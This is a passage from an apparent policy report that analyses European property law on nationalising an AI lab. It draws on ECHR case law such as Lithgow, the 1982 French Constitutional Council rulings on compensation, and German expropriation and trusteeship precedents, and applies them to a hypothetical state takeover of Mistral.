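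A government would almost certainly meet this standard if it took over an AI lab to prevent attacks on power grids or to stop a few firms from becoming too powerful. Alphabet could argue that regulation would have been enough, but under *James* that argument alone would not defeat the takeover. The owners in the British nationalisation cases recognised this problem, so they mostly accepted the takeovers and challenged the compensation.

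### Whether the article was meant to guarantee payment

The article does not mention compensation, but in *James* the court treated it as part of the fair balance. The state fails to strike that balance if an owner has to bear "an individual and excessive burden". The court reasoned that European legal systems allow the state to take property without payment only in exceptional circumstances, and that the right to property would be "largely illusory and ineffective" if the Convention had no similar principle. The state must therefore normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, but it can pay less than the full market value for a legitimate purpose such as economic reform or social justice.

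Nagi (2024), in *A Future Constitutional Battleground?*, argues that the court restored a right to compensation that the drafters had deliberately taken out. British Conservatives who influenced the first draft of the Convention, such as David Maxwell Fyfe, wanted to protect owners from programmes like the Attlee government's nationalisations. Labour ministers first kept property out of the main Convention. When the states negotiated a separate protocol on property, Belgium proposed a right to fair compensation, and Labour resisted until the other governments dropped the idea. Nagi thinks they were right to drop it, because the value of property is partly a political question. For example, a community might reasonably refuse to pay an owner for value that public investment had created, or might want to pay less to owners who had polluted rivers.

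In *James*, the court supported much of this history when it acknowledged that the drafters had removed an express right to compensation after the United Kingdom and other states opposed it. One of its judges, Thór Vilhjálmsson, took the same view as Nagi, that the article contains no such right. But the drafters' refusal to guarantee compensation does not show that they wanted judges to ignore payment when deciding whether a taking was fair. The British government also weakened the historical argument by accepting in the same case that the article generally requires payment.

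The drafters agreed that the reference to international law required compensation for foreigners. The court relied on this to hold that a state's own nationals cannot use the principles of international law. Foreign owners such as Jingye may therefore have a stronger claim.

### *Lithgow*: paying 1974 prices in 1977

The main ruling on payment for nationalised companies is the European Court of Human Rights' *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom* (1986). It concerned nationalisations under the Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977. Labour had promised them before winning the election of 28 February 1974, and it announced the payment terms in March 1975. Two bills then ran out of parliamentary time. The third became law in March 1977, and the companies passed into state ownership between April and July.

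The Act valued shares at their average price on the London Stock Exchange between September 1973 and the day of the 1974 election. Ministers chose this period because the prospect of nationalisation might distort later prices. But most of the companies were not listed, so valuers had to estimate what investors would have paid for their shares if they had been. For profitable companies, valuers usually multiplied the after-tax profit by a ratio taken from comparable listed companies. If Fenside had earned £400,000 and similar companies were selling for ten times their profits, its shares would have been worth £4 million.

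Growth after February 1974 counted only if a sensible investor could have predicted it then. Marsh would still have received £4 million if Fenside's profits had unexpectedly doubled by 1977, or if they had collapsed and Fenside had stayed on the list of companies to nationalise. Ministers removed one insolvent shipbuilder, Drypool, from the list to avoid paying its shareholders the old price.

The owners of seven businesses complained to Strasbourg that they had received less than they thought their companies were worth when the state took them.

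| Business | Compensation | Owners' valuation at vesting |
|---|---|---|
| British Aircraft Corporation | £95 million | £350 million |
| Vickers Shipbuilding | £14.45 million | £25 million |
| Yarrow Shipbuilders | £6 million | £16 million |
| Vosper Thornycroft | £5.3 million | £37.7 million |
| Kincaid | £3.8 million | £18 million |
| Brooke Marine | £1.8 million | £5 million |
| Hall Russell | £1.5 million | £3.5 million |

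The owners' figures imply that they received between 14% and 58% of the value of their businesses. The government did not dispute the figures in detail, because it considered them irrelevant to the formula in the Act, so nobody tested them properly. But Vosper Thornycroft's accounts also suggest that some payments were low. When the state took the company, it was earning pre-tax profits at a rate of about £7.85 million a year, and its owner received £5.3 million for the whole business.

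The Conservative government elected in 1979 called the terms "grossly unfair to some of the companies" but kept them. Many people had already sold shares on the basis of the announced terms, and changing them would have been unfair to those sellers.

The court found no violation. It held that the state's wide latitude covered the compensation terms as well as the decision to nationalise, since the same political considerations shaped both. It also allowed the standard of compensation to differ from the one for ordinary compulsory purchases of land, because valuing a whole industry is much more complicated and needs a common formula.

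The owners complained mainly about losing three years of growth. The court answered that Parliament had to fix a formula in advance, and that the state had taken the risk of decline as well as the benefit of growth. A leading index of industrial shares averaged 316.5 in February 1974, fell to 160.1 that December and reached 443.1 in July 1977, so a later valuation period could have left the owners better or worse off. Government help, and even the prospect of nationalisation, might also have caused some of the growth.

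The owners also wanted an adjustment for inflation, because retail prices had risen by more than 80% between January 1974 and June 1977. The court noted that share prices had risen much less, so this adjustment would have given the owners more than other investors got. The owners had also received dividends, within limits, until vesting, and interest on the compensation afterwards.

The owners' last general complaint was that the formula ignored the value of control. Someone buying a whole company normally pays more per share than someone buying a few shares, and the owners put the average premium at 34% in early 1977. The court replied that a takeover bidder has to persuade shareholders to sell, whereas Parliament can compel them. The court also doubted whether anyone would have wanted to buy such large stakes in these industries.

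Five of the 18 judges dissented on the lost growth. They accepted the method and the use of an earlier valuation period, but thought the law should have included an adjustment after the failed bills delayed the takeover by about 18 months. They had a good point, because Parliament could have adjusted the payments with a formula, without reopening each valuation. The court's argument about shared risk is also less convincing because ministers could drop a company that had failed. But the majority asked only whether Parliament's choice was reasonable, and the need for settled terms was a respectable defence of that choice.

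A three-year gap could cost the owners of an AI lab much more. ASML's investment in September 2025 valued Mistral at nearly €12 billion. By the next funding round, a year later, Mistral's value had risen by about half, excluding the money raised in that round.

*Lithgow* also allowed Parliament to make shareholders negotiate as a group. Each company's shareholders had one representative, who could take a dispute to an arbitration tribunal. Sir William Lithgow owned 28% of Kincaid and thought the agreed price was too low. The court assumed that he could not go to the tribunal himself and found this acceptable by 14 votes to four. The European Commission of Human Rights considered a disagreement between shareholders of another shipbuilder in *Scotts' of Greenock (Est'd 1711) Ltd and Lithgows Limited v. United Kingdom* (1987). The owner of 60% wanted to accept £2.5 million, the owner of the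 other 40% told the representative to refuse, and the representative accepted for both. A similar system would suit a company like Mistral, whose many investors might want very different prices.

### How little a state can pay

*Lithgow* allows a state to pay much less than the owner thinks fair, but paying nothing usually breaches the article. *Holy Monasteries v. Greece* (1994) concerned a Greek law that presumed large areas of monastery land belonged to the state unless the monasteries could produce particular kinds of proof. Some of the monasteries had held their land for centuries without formal title deeds. The court accepted that Greece had a legitimate aim, which included stopping illegal sales, but found a violation because the law provided no compensation.

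The court reached the same result in *The Former King of Greece and Others v. Greece* (2000), after Greece took the deposed royal family's estates. The government argued that the family had benefited from privileges and tax exemptions. The court decided that these might reduce the amount due but could not justify paying nothing.

Germany justified paying no compensation in very unusual circumstances. After the Second World War, the Soviet authorities broke up large estates in eastern Germany. The land reform targeted owners of more than 100 hectares, as well as Nazis and war criminals (Deutsch, 2005, *Expropriation without Compensation*). "New farmers" received plots that they could not freely sell. In March 1990, a few months before reunification, East Germany's parliament removed the restrictions, which made the farmers' heirs full owners. In 1992, reunified Germany passed a law that took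 the land, without compensation, from heirs who had not been farming it (German History in Documents and Images).

In *Jahn and Others v. Germany*, a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the heirs in 2004, but the court's 17-judge Grand Chamber found no violation in 2005, by 11 votes to six. The majority relied on the uncertain legal position during reunification, the short time before the German parliament corrected it, and the heirs' undeserved windfall. An AI company whose investors had paid for its research would be in a very different position. In the Northern Rock case, the law required the state to pay the value of the shares, which the independent valuer assessed as nil, so that decision is not a second exception of this kind.

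A very small payment can also breach the article. In *Vistiņš and Perepjolkins v. Latvia* (2012), the state took land at the port of Riga that two men had received as gifts in 1994. It capped payment based on the land's official value in 1940. One of the men received about €850 for land whose official value was by then about €900,000. The dissenting judges at the European Court of Human Rights said that the majority found a violation because of this "extreme disproportion", and that it might have accepted a payment far below the market price.

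The most difficult case for a government nationalising one AI lab is *Scordino v. Italy (No. 1)* (2006), about land taken for housing. The court found that compensation of about half the market value was too little. It said that when a state takes a single property on its own, rather than as part of a programme of economic or social reform, often only full compensation will be reasonably related to the property's value.

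The lab's owner would therefore argue that the takeover was an isolated purchase of one company. The government would answer that valuing a lab is more like valuing an aircraft maker than a piece of land, and that it was acting to protect national security. The Northern Rock case supports the government, because the courts allowed it wide latitude even though that takeover also involved a single company. But that case arose in a banking crisis, and the company had survived on state loans. For a solvent, profitable lab that had never needed public money, a payment close to market value would be much safer.

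For now, British courts are likely to judge a nationalisation by the standards the Strasbourg court set in 1986. Landlords challenging the Leasehold and Freehold Reform Act 2024 argued that the court has since become stricter. They relied on *Lindheim v. Norway* (2012), in which it ruled against a law that let tenants extend their leases indefinitely while paying less than 0.25% of the land's market value each year. The judgment mentioned a trend towards stronger protection of property. The High Court was not persuaded, because the Strasbourg court had not explained what the trend was, *Lindheim* concerned control of use, and later cases continued to apply the principles in *James*.

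### Model weights and trade secrets as possessions

The court has held that the right to property also covers intellectual property. In *Anheuser-Busch Inc. v. Portugal* (2007), the American brewer applied to register "Budweiser" as a trade mark in Portugal, but lost to a Czech brewer with an earlier claim to the name. The Grand Chamber decided that even an application for a trade mark was a possession, because the applicant could sell or license it to others. Anheuser-Busch still lost the case, because the Portuguese courts had not acted arbitrarily in settling a dispute between two companies.

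The same reasoning suggests that model weights are possessions, since a lab can license them or charge customers to use them. Weights are also usually trade secrets, and in *Veolia v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2010), a case about a waste company's contract, the English Court of Appeal accepted that valuable confidential business information could be a possession. No court appears to have decided whether model weights are possessions. The article protects what someone already owns, not the hope of future income, so a lab could claim for its existing models but not separately for ones it had yet to train. Expected profits could still increase the value of its shares.

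If the state takes all the shares in a lab, the company keeps the weights, and the shareholders' compensation should reflect their value. The outcome is less clear if ministers demand only a copy of the weights. The lab would keep the original and could still sell access to it, so the government would argue that it had only controlled the use of the lab's property rather than taken it. British courts accepted a similar argument in 2016 about the plain packaging law, which stopped tobacco companies from displaying their logos on cigarette packets. The companies still owned their trade marks and received no compensation.

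The lab would reply that the weights are valuable because nobody else has them. The strength of this argument would depend on what the government did with the copy. The lab would lose very little if officials tested it for dangerous capabilities on a secure computer. If they published it, competitors could use the model for free, and the lab could lose almost as much as if the state had taken the weights and deleted the original.

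### Enforcing the right

A British owner has to start in the domestic courts, which apply the article through the Human Rights Act 1998. The Act makes it unlawful for ministers to breach Convention rights. If regulations transferring a lab, or setting the compensation, breached the right to property, a court could quash them and might award damages. This gives owners more protection than ordinary judicial review, in which judges mainly consider whether a minister acted rationally and within the law. In a human-rights claim, the judges decide for themselves whether the measure is fair, as the High Court explained in the leasehold case, though they give weight to the government's view.

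The main exception is that ministers do not act unlawfully if an Act of Parliament leaves them no choice. A government worried about litigation would therefore put its harshest valuation assumptions in the Act, as it did for Northern Rock. Judges must try to interpret an Act consistently with the Convention. If they cannot, they can only make a declaration of incompatibility, after which ministers may change the law by a fast-track order. The Institute for Government expects governments to avoid this risk by ensuring their bills are compatible, which may mean providing for compensation from the start.

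British judges decide whether an Act is proportionate by asking whether its aim is important enough to justify limiting the right, whether the Act is logically connected to that aim, whether something less intrusive would have worked almost as well, and whether the harm to the owner outweighs the benefit. They usually defer heavily to Parliament on economic policy and national security. They avoid judging the quality of Parliament's debates, so the owner of an AI lab could not win just by showing that MPs had passed the Act in a day and barely discussed the price. The High Court took this approach in October 2025 when it dismissed the landlords' claims.

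An owner who loses in the British courts has four months from the final decision to apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Strasbourg court orders interim measures only in exceptional cases of irreparable harm, mostly threats to someone's life or safety, so it is very unlikely to stop the shares from vesting. Its final judgments are binding, and a committee of the member states' governments checks whether the losing state has complied.

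Damages may be lower than the value of the property. The former King of Greece won €12 million and two relatives shared €1.2 million, far less than they had asked for. The court reasoned that Greece had been entitled to take the estates and was at fault only for not paying, so it did not owe their full value. If a state had no right to take the property, the court may order it to return the property or pay what it is worth. An AI lab's owner who complained only about the price would probably get money rather than the lab back.

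The court also depends on governments to pay the compensation it awards. In 2014 it ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion to the shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and Russia never paid. The United Kingdom has a much better record, but the process is slow. The shipbuilders lost their companies in 1977 and did not get the judgment in *Lithgow* until July 1986.

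## France: the 1982 ruling on fair payment in advance

French governments face a stricter rule on payment than British ones. The European Court of Human Rights lets a state pay well below market value when it nationalises a whole industry, but the French constitution requires fair payment before the owner loses the property. In January 1982 the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, used this rule to block a very large nationalisation programme. Within a month, Parliament passed a corrected law, which cost about a fifth more.

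The programme came from President François Mitterrand's Socialist government, which took office in 1981. The Sénat's *Projet de loi de nationalisation* (1981) names five industrial groups that the state would take: Compagnie générale d'électricité, Saint-Gobain, Pechiney-Ugine-Kuhlmann, Rhône-Poulenc and Thomson-Brandt. The state would also take 36 banks and two financial companies, Suez and Paribas, which held stakes in many other businesses. In each case, the company's shares would be transferred to the state.

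In Parliament, the opposition could do little for shareholders, because the French constitution bars members from proposing amendments that add to public spending. Proposals for a minimum interest rate of 11% on the compensation, or for faster repayment, failed on this ground. But any 60 deputies or 60 senators can refer a law to the Council before the president signs it. 174 senators referred this law on 18 December 1981, the evening it passed, and 123 deputies did the same the next day.

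### Property in 1789 and in 1946

The French constitution incorporates older texts, including the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen and the preamble to the 1946 constitution. Article 17 of the Declaration lets the state take property only when public necessity, established by law, clearly requires it, and only for compensation that is "just" and "prior", meaning paid beforehand. The ninth paragraph of the preamble provides that any business that is or becomes a national public service or a de facto monopoly must become public property, but it does not mention payment.

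The government and some lawyers had argued that Article 17 was out of date, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale* (Dailly, Chérioux and Fourcade, 1982), a report by three senators who opposed the nationalisations. The Conseil constitutionnel disagreed, mainly on historical grounds, in its *Décision n° 81-132 DC du 16 janvier 1982* (1982). In May 1946 French voters rejected a draft constitution with a new declaration of rights that treated property differently. They then approved the constitutions of 1946 and 1958, which both reaffirmed the 1789 declaration. The ninth paragraph therefore applied alongside Article 17, and the state had to pay for a monopoly as it would for any other business.

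The ninth paragraph does not seem to limit nationalisation to monopolies and public services, because the Council upheld the choice of companies without asking whether any of them was either. Many of the companies had competitors, so the paragraph could also have been a problem for the government if the Council had treated it as a complete list of what the state may nationalise.

### Why the Council accepted the nationalisations

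The government had told Parliament that it needed these companies to deal with the economic crisis, promote growth and fight unemployment. The Council said it would reject Parliament's judgment on this only for a "manifest error", or obvious mistake. This is a generous reading of Article 17, which requires the need for a taking to be obvious, but it means that nine appointed judges don't have to decide whether state ownership creates jobs. The Council also said that a programme could breach the Declaration by restricting private property and free enterprise too much, but that the opponents had not shown that this one did.

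Parliament could also name the five industrial groups in the law. The Council thought each group's specific characteristics ruled out a useful comparison with companies left off the list. A French government therefore doesn't need to disguise its target behind a general description, as the British government did with steel.

The law nationalised banks with at least one billion francs in deposits from French residents, with some exceptions. The Council accepted the exception for banks with majority foreign ownership because, although they had the same legal status as other banks, nationalising them might have caused difficulties abroad that would have harmed the programme. It struck down the exception for banks controlled by mutual or cooperative societies because nothing in their status or activity justified treating them differently.

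The opposition had gone to the Council to stop nationalisations, but its ruling led the government to add three cooperative banks to the list. The prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, told the Assembly he found it absurd to nationalise them.

### Why bonds counted as payment in advance

The law gave shareholders bonds instead of cash, repayable over 15 years. The Council nevertheless found this was payment in advance, because the bonds were "sufficiently equivalent" to cash. Shareholders could sell them immediately on the stock exchange. The interest rate matched the market yield on long-term, fixed-rate government loans and changed every six months, so a bond with a face value of 1,000 francs should have sold for about 1,000 francs. The state would draw lots each year to decide which bonds to repay, and the average wait would be seven and a half years.

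The reasoning depends on the market for the bonds. If the state had paid low interest or banned the sale of the bonds, holders would have had only a promise of money later. The bill allowed up to three months after publication for the bonds to reach shareholders, although interest ran from 1 January 1982. The Council treated the holders as receiving the bonds on the day they lost their shares, so it evidently did not require delivery on that exact day.

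### The first formula and its faults

The first law valued each listed company from three figures:

A company's value equals 50% of its average stock-market value in 1978–80, plus 25% of its net book assets at the end of 1980, plus 25% of ten times its average annual profit in 1978–80.

Shares in Valbrune, an imaginary pump maker, rose steadily from 60 francs at the start of 1978 to 140 at the end of 1980, averaging 100. The company's own accounts show net assets of 120 francs a share and an average yearly profit of 8 francs a share. The formula gives 50 francs for the share price, 30 for net assets and 20 for profit, a total of 100 francs a share, although investors had recently been paying 140.

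The Council accepted that Parliament could not use the price on the day of the takeover, because the prospect of nationalisation had distorted it. It allowed a formula based on past prices if the result was reasonably close to what the value would have been on the day of transfer without the expected takeover. Simplicity and speed were legitimate aims, but they could not justify paying any owner less than a fair amount.

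The formula failed this test because it used prices going back to 1978 without correcting for inflation. It also treated companies the same whether their share prices were rising or falling. If Valbrune's share price had fallen from 140 francs to 60, its average would still have been 100 and its shareholders would have received the same payment.

The other two figures should have corrected this, but they left out subsidiaries. Suppose Valbrune owns factories through other companies, and including them raises its assets to 280 francs a share and its profit to 18. The formula would then give 165 francs. Two otherwise identical businesses could receive very different payments because one had put its factories into subsidiaries. Shareholders would also lose their 1981 dividends, since interest on the bonds ran only from 1982.

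For unlisted banks, the law based the valuation only on book assets and profits, weighted equally. The Council considered this worse because there was no share price to reduce the effect of the errors.

The Council struck down the pricing articles and held that the rest of the law could not take effect without them, so the president could not sign any of it. Michel Charzat, who presented the replacement bill for the Assembly's committee, pointed out that 44 of the 51 articles had nevertheless passed the review (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral*, 1982).

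### The corrected formula

The Sénat's *Projet de loi de nationalisation* (1982) gives the replacement for listed companies:

Value = 1.14 × (the company's stock-market value in its best month from October 1980 to March 1981 + its dividends for 1980).

Each month's price was an average. The period ended before the presidential election. The extra 14% was for inflation in 1981. The state used the 1980 dividends in place of those for 1981, so it deducted any 1981 dividends the company had already paid.

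If Valbrune's best monthly average was 140 francs and it paid a dividend of 5, its shareholders would get 1.14 × 145, or about 165 francs, instead of 100. If its price had been falling and its best monthly average was 65, they would get about 80 francs, less than under the law that the Council had rejected for underpaying.

Real companies diverged in the same way. Dailly and colleagues calculated these prices per share, rounded here to the nearest franc:

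| Company | First formula | Corrected formula | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compagnie générale d'électricité | 334 | 492 | +47% |
| Paribas | 227 | 312 | +38% |
| Suez | 344 | 423 | +23% |
| Thomson-Brandt | 251 | 307 | +22% |
| Saint-Gobain | 156 | 175 | +12% |
| Pechiney-Ugine-Kuhlmann | 114 | 124 | +9% |
| Rhône-Poulenc | 136 | 121 | −11% |

The total cost, including a rough estimate for the unlisted banks, rose 21%, from about 35.5 billion francs to 43 billion. Charzat noted that the state would pay 15% to 20% less than the headline figure, because public bodies already owned some of the shares and would mostly keep them.

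The senators thought the new formula still gave too low a price. They calculated what the first formula would have given with subsidiaries included and with share prices from early 1981. The new price was 7% to 36% below that figure for all five industrial groups. The company data came from the companies' managers, who had no reason to understate it. But investors often value a company at less than its book assets, so the gap does not prove that the stock-market price was unfair.

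The senators' complaint about the chemical companies was stronger. The chosen six months came just after an oil shock, when chemical shares were low across Europe, and Rhône-Poulenc's shareholders had paid 139 francs for new shares in late 1979. The senators suggested looking for the best month over a full year. The worst case involved employees who held shares in banks that were already mostly state-owned. These shares traded so rarely that their market price was a poor guide to their value, and the payment for a Crédit Lyonnais share fell from 765 francs to 342.

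The government abandoned a fixed formula for unlisted banks. Instead, a five-member commission would value each bank. Its members would be four senior office-holders, including the governor of the Banque de France and the head of the national audit court, and one member of the Economic and Social Council. The commission would start from the bank's assets and profits, compare it with listed banks, and adjust for events up to 30 June 1982. These banks would pass to the state only on 1 July, when the commission had finished.

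The opposition went back to the Council, which upheld the new law on 11 February 1982 in decision 82-139 DC. A stock-market formula could therefore satisfy Article 17 even though it produced low prices for some companies.

### How part of Paribas got away

Paribas was the hardest of these companies to nationalise, because so much of it was abroad. Dailly and colleagues put its portfolio at 6.3 billion francs, half of it in foreign companies. Its board had already worried about nationalisation in the late 1970s, when the left looked likely to win an election, and had moved capital into new ventures outside France, according to the company history *Compagnie Financiere de Paribas*.

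Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that in 1981 the chairman of Paribas, Pierre Moussa, moved almost $200 million of the group's international assets from the French parent to its Swiss subsidiary, Paribas-Suisse. A group of investors then bought 60% of Paribas-Suisse through a Swiss finance company, Pargesa. The buyers included the New York investment bank A. G. Becker, in which Paribas owned more than a fifth. In a motion published by the Sénat, Communist senators complained that the scheme had also used a Belgian subsidiary and had put part of the group outside the scope of the nationalisation law while Parliament was still debating it.

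The scheme worked because a share transfer gives the state only what the company owns at the time of the transfer. If Valbrune owned all of a Swiss company and sold 60% of it the week before the transfer, the state would get the remaining 40% and whatever Valbrune had received for the rest. If the price was fair, the state would lose no money, but it would lose control of the Swiss company, and no French law could force the Swiss buyers to give it back.

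Moussa lost his job over the affair. White (1981), in *An unacceptable face*, found this surprising, because Moussa had seemed the leading French financier most likely to get on with the Socialists. Moussa did have a commercial reason to worry about state ownership. Becker's president said his bank would not keep a partner controlled by the French state (Multinational Monitor, October 1981).

The Council also considered assets abroad, though it did not rule on Moussa's sales. The law let the managers of nationalised companies sell foreign subsidiaries and branches where local law or practice made this necessary. The opposition argued that international law forbids a nationalisation from having effects abroad. The Council answered that a company with its head office in France owns all its assets, wherever they are, and that Parliament can decide who manages the company. Another country might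 refuse to cooperate, but the Council considered this a practical obstacle, not a limit on Parliament's power.

The Constitutional Council struck down the managers' power to sell for a different reason. Under Article 34 of the constitution, Parliament must set the rules for moving businesses from the public sector to the private sector, and this law had left the decision entirely to managers, unchecked. The government dropped the power from the second bill. Dailly and colleagues warned that a company forced to sell a foreign subsidiary would then have no lawful way to do so.

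The second bill came after Paribas had lost control of Paribas-Suisse. It included a safeguard against schemes like Moussa's, but only for the unlisted banks. Until the state took over a bank, a government commissioner would attend its board meetings, could ask for any document, and could veto decisions that might affect the bank's position. The bank could appeal to the finance minister, and the veto lapsed if the minister did not decide within 15 days.

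### The bill on ArcelorMittal France

The French left has recently tried to nationalise another industrial company, the steelmaker ArcelorMittal France. The party La France insoumise introduced a bill after the company announced 600 job cuts. The National Assembly passed it in November 2025 by 127 votes to 41, against the government's wishes, as Eurometal's *French Parliament backs ArcelorMittal nationalisation in fiery midnight vote* reported. Supporters put the cost at €3 billion.

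The Senate's finance committee considered nationalisation costly and ineffective, and the full Senate rejected the bill a week later, on 25 February 2026 (Sénat, 2026). The Assembly passed it again on 11 June by 106 votes to 49. The left voted for it, the right and President Macron's supporters voted against, and the far-right Rassemblement national abstained, according to *La nationalisation d'ArcelorMittal de nouveau votée par l'Assemblée* (Bonnefous, 2026).

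The bill then returned to the Senate, which does not appear to have voted on it again by early December. If the two houses keep disagreeing, only the government can ask the Assembly to make the final decision. The current government opposes the bill, so it is unlikely to become law unless the government changes.

The bill's rules on price might also fail under the 1982 ruling. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à la nationalisation d'ArcelorMittal France* (2026), in the first version the Assembly passed, would have a commission value the company but cap the valuation at the average real value of its shares between October 2024 and September 2025. If the company were worth more on the day of transfer, the cap would stop the commission from paying what the Council requires. The period is also a poor choice for avoiding the effects of nationalisation talk, because President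 Macron was already publicly rejecting a takeover in May 2025. A cap might survive if the law adjusted it for inflation and later changes in the business.

### What a law taking Mistral would need

The 1982 rule still applies. In a commentary on a 2021 case, the Conseil constitutionnel (2021) said that expropriation requires fair compensation, paid in advance. No court has applied the rule to an AI lab, so what follows is inferred from the 1982 decision.

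Choosing Mistral would be the easy part, because Parliament could name the company without having to show that it was a monopoly. In the debates, the government would need to explain why public ownership was necessary, for example to keep French control of a model that the armed forces relied on. The Council would probably accept the explanation unless it was obviously wrong. If the law left out the French subsidiaries of American labs, the government could defend the exclusion by citing the risk of a dispute with the United States, as it did for foreign-owned banks.

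Setting a lawful price would be much harder. Shareholders would be entitled to the value of their shares on the day of transfer, excluding any rise or fall caused by the expected takeover. The British shipbuilding formula, which used old share prices and did not correct for inflation, satisfied the European Court of Human Rights but would very probably fail before the Constitutional Council. Mistral's value has changed so quickly that even the price from its last funding round might need updating. The valuation would also have to include its subsidiaries. If investors hold shares with different rights, the law would have to price each kind separately, because the Council requires fair payment for each owner.

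Mistral has no stock-market price, so the closest model is the valuation commission for unlisted banks. That commission could compare the unlisted banks with 18 listed French banks, but there are no listed French AI labs like Mistral.

When France took the shares, it would have to give shareholders cash, or bonds they could sell at once for about their face value. It could not take the company first and appoint a valuer months later, as Britain did with British Steel. But the Council said in 1982 that payment would not have been "prior" if shareholders had been unable to receive most of the value on the planned date, which suggests that the state could pay most of a careful estimate at once and the balance after a full valuation. Charzat proposed something similar for the unlisted banks, but the government chose to wait for the commission instead, so the Council never ruled on it.

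The state would not have to buy the shares held by its own investment bank, Bpifrance, because the Council allowed public bodies to remain shareholders in nationalised companies.

Waiting for a valuation would give Mistral's managers time to sell, license or move its assets. A commissioner with a veto could block the sale of a foreign subsidiary or a licence for its best models, since the board would normally have to approve these. But the 1982 veto covered decisions by a company's governing bodies, and an employee can copy model weights to a server abroad without such a decision. A law on Mistral would therefore need a direct ban on moving the weights, in force before the debate on price began. Parliament would have to pass that ban separately, because the main law could not take effect until the Constitutional Council finished its review, which normally takes up to a month.

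## Germany, the Netherlands and the limits set by EU law

Germany and the Netherlands, unlike France, can take a company first and pay later. In 2013 the Dutch government expropriated the owners of the bank SNS Reaal in a single day. In 2022 the German government put Gazprom's German business under state control by ministerial order. Both governments relied mainly on laws written for banks or energy suppliers, and neither country has a similar law for AI labs.

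### Expropriation and socialisation in Germany

Article 14(3) of Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), allows expropriation only for the public good, and only by or under a statute that sets out the kind and amount of compensation. The amount must fairly balance the public interest against the interests of those affected, who can dispute it in the ordinary courts. A statute that lacks these compensation rules is void, and a court cannot make it valid by awarding compensation itself. The British steel Act of 2026 would probably have failed this test, because it left most of the payment rules to later regulations.

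The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1968 that fair compensation can sometimes be less than market value. The case concerned a law that Hamburg passed after a flood in 1962, which took the land under its dykes into public ownership. The court also said that parliament should take property directly by statute only in exceptional cases, because the owners then have no official order to challenge in the administrative courts. A German law on AI labs would therefore normally authorise the government to take the shares, rather than transfer them directly.

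German courts also ask whether an expropriation is necessary. The government may not expropriate a lab if it could buy the shares on reasonable terms or achieve the same aim by regulation. An owner who thinks regulation would be enough therefore has a better argument in Germany than at the European Court of Human Rights.

Article 15 provides a second route, usually called socialisation. A statute can transfer land, natural resources and means of production to public ownership, or to another form of public enterprise, under the same compensation rule. The purpose must be to run the property for the common good. This would suit a government that wanted to offer a lab's model to everyone at cost, but it would be a poor fit for one that wanted the lab's profits for its budget.

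Lawyers disagree about what "means of production" covers. The narrow reading covers only the plant and equipment that make goods, which leaves out banks, insurers and other service companies. The drafting history supports this reading, because the Weimar constitution of 1919 had allowed the socialisation of "private economic enterprises" and the Basic Law's drafters chose a narrower phrase. The wide reading covers any business that produces goods or services. Its supporters argue that Article 15 exists to let a democracy control economic power, much of which now lies with service companies.

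An AI lab's chips and data centres are equipment, though under a strict version of the narrow reading they would also have to make goods. Model weights are harder to classify. Customers use them to produce software or images, much as a factory uses a machine, but weights are not physical and labs normally sell access to them as a service. The wide reading fits weights better, since it would be odd if the state could socialise a printing press but not the model that writes and lays out the book. But a court that gave more weight to the drafting history could exclude them, and no court has decided the point.

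No German legislature appears to have taken a company under Article 15. The nearest attempt is in Berlin, where 59% of valid votes in a 2021 referendum supported socialising the homes of large property companies. A commission appointed by the city concluded in 2023, by a majority, that Berlin could pass such a law and pay the owners less than market value. Its members disagreed on whether the law would have to meet the usual proportionality test. The commission did not have to define "means of production", because Article 15 lists land separately.

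### Hypo Real Estate, Gazprom and Uniper

Hypo Real Estate, a Munich property lender, nearly collapsed in the autumn of 2008 and survived on state guarantees. In April 2009 parliament passed the Rescue Takeover Act, which let the government expropriate the shares of a financial company by regulation if no milder measure would keep the financial system stable. The government had to start any expropriation by the end of June. Compensation for listed shares depended on their recent market price.

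The government never used the power. It offered shareholders €1.39 a share, and its stake reached 47%. In June a shareholders' meeting approved an issue of new shares that only the state could buy, which raised its stake to 90%. The state then took the remaining shares through a squeeze-out, under company law rather than Article 14(3). This procedure lets a very large shareholder force the others to sell, and the state paid them €1.30 a share. The threat of expropriation probably helped, since shareholders who refused the offer had little reason to expect a better price later.

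During the 2022 energy crisis, Germany took control of Gazprom Germania before it took ownership. At the end of March, Gazprom tried to transfer this German subsidiary to an obscure Russian buyer, who ordered its liquidation. On 4 April the economics ministry made the Federal Network Agency, the energy regulator, the subsidiary's trustee. The agency could then vote the shares and replace the managers, while the owner kept legal title.

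The first order relied on foreign trade law. In June the ministry placed the trusteeship under the Energy Security Act instead, which parliament had just amended. The Act allows a trusteeship when there is a concrete danger that a company will stop doing its part in supplying energy and that supplies will suffer. Each order lasts up to six months, and the ministry can extend it. The Act also allows expropriation as a last resort, with compensation.

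In November 2022 the ministry used another power in the same Act to reduce Gazprom Germania's share capital to zero and issue new shares to the state for about €226 million. This cancelled Gazprom's shares rather than transferring them. The company, now called Sefe, had been close to insolvency and depended on huge state loans, so the government could argue that the old shares were worthless. British judges had accepted similar reasoning for Northern Rock. ntv's *Privatisierung ehemaliger Gazprom-Tochter könnte Milliarden bringen* (2026) reports that the government wants to privatise Sefe, which could raise billions, and raises the question of who is entitled to the money. A high sale price would not prove that the shares had value in 2022, because public money has since kept the business running.

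Germany put Rosneft's two German companies, which held stakes in three refineries, into trusteeship in September 2022. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the first order in March 2023, accepting that the ministry could act without hearing Rosneft beforehand because a warning might have led the company to move its assets out of reach. That reasoning would help a government that feared a lab would copy its weights abroad.

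The Rosneft trusteeship no longer has an end date. Rosneft has sued over this, but the case is on hold, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026). An owner who cannot vote its shares for four years has lost much of what makes them valuable, and the longer this lasts, the stronger the argument that the state should compensate the owner.

Uniper, Germany's largest gas importer, became state-owned by agreement. It was losing more than €100 million a day replacing Russian gas, and its Finnish majority owner, Fortum, wanted to stop supporting it. In September 2022 the government agreed to buy Fortum's shares for €1.70 each, about half a billion euros in total, and to buy €8 billion of new shares. Fortum also recovered a €4 billion loan and was released from a €4 billion guarantee. Uniper's shareholders approved the rescue in December, and the state ended up with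 about 99% of the company.

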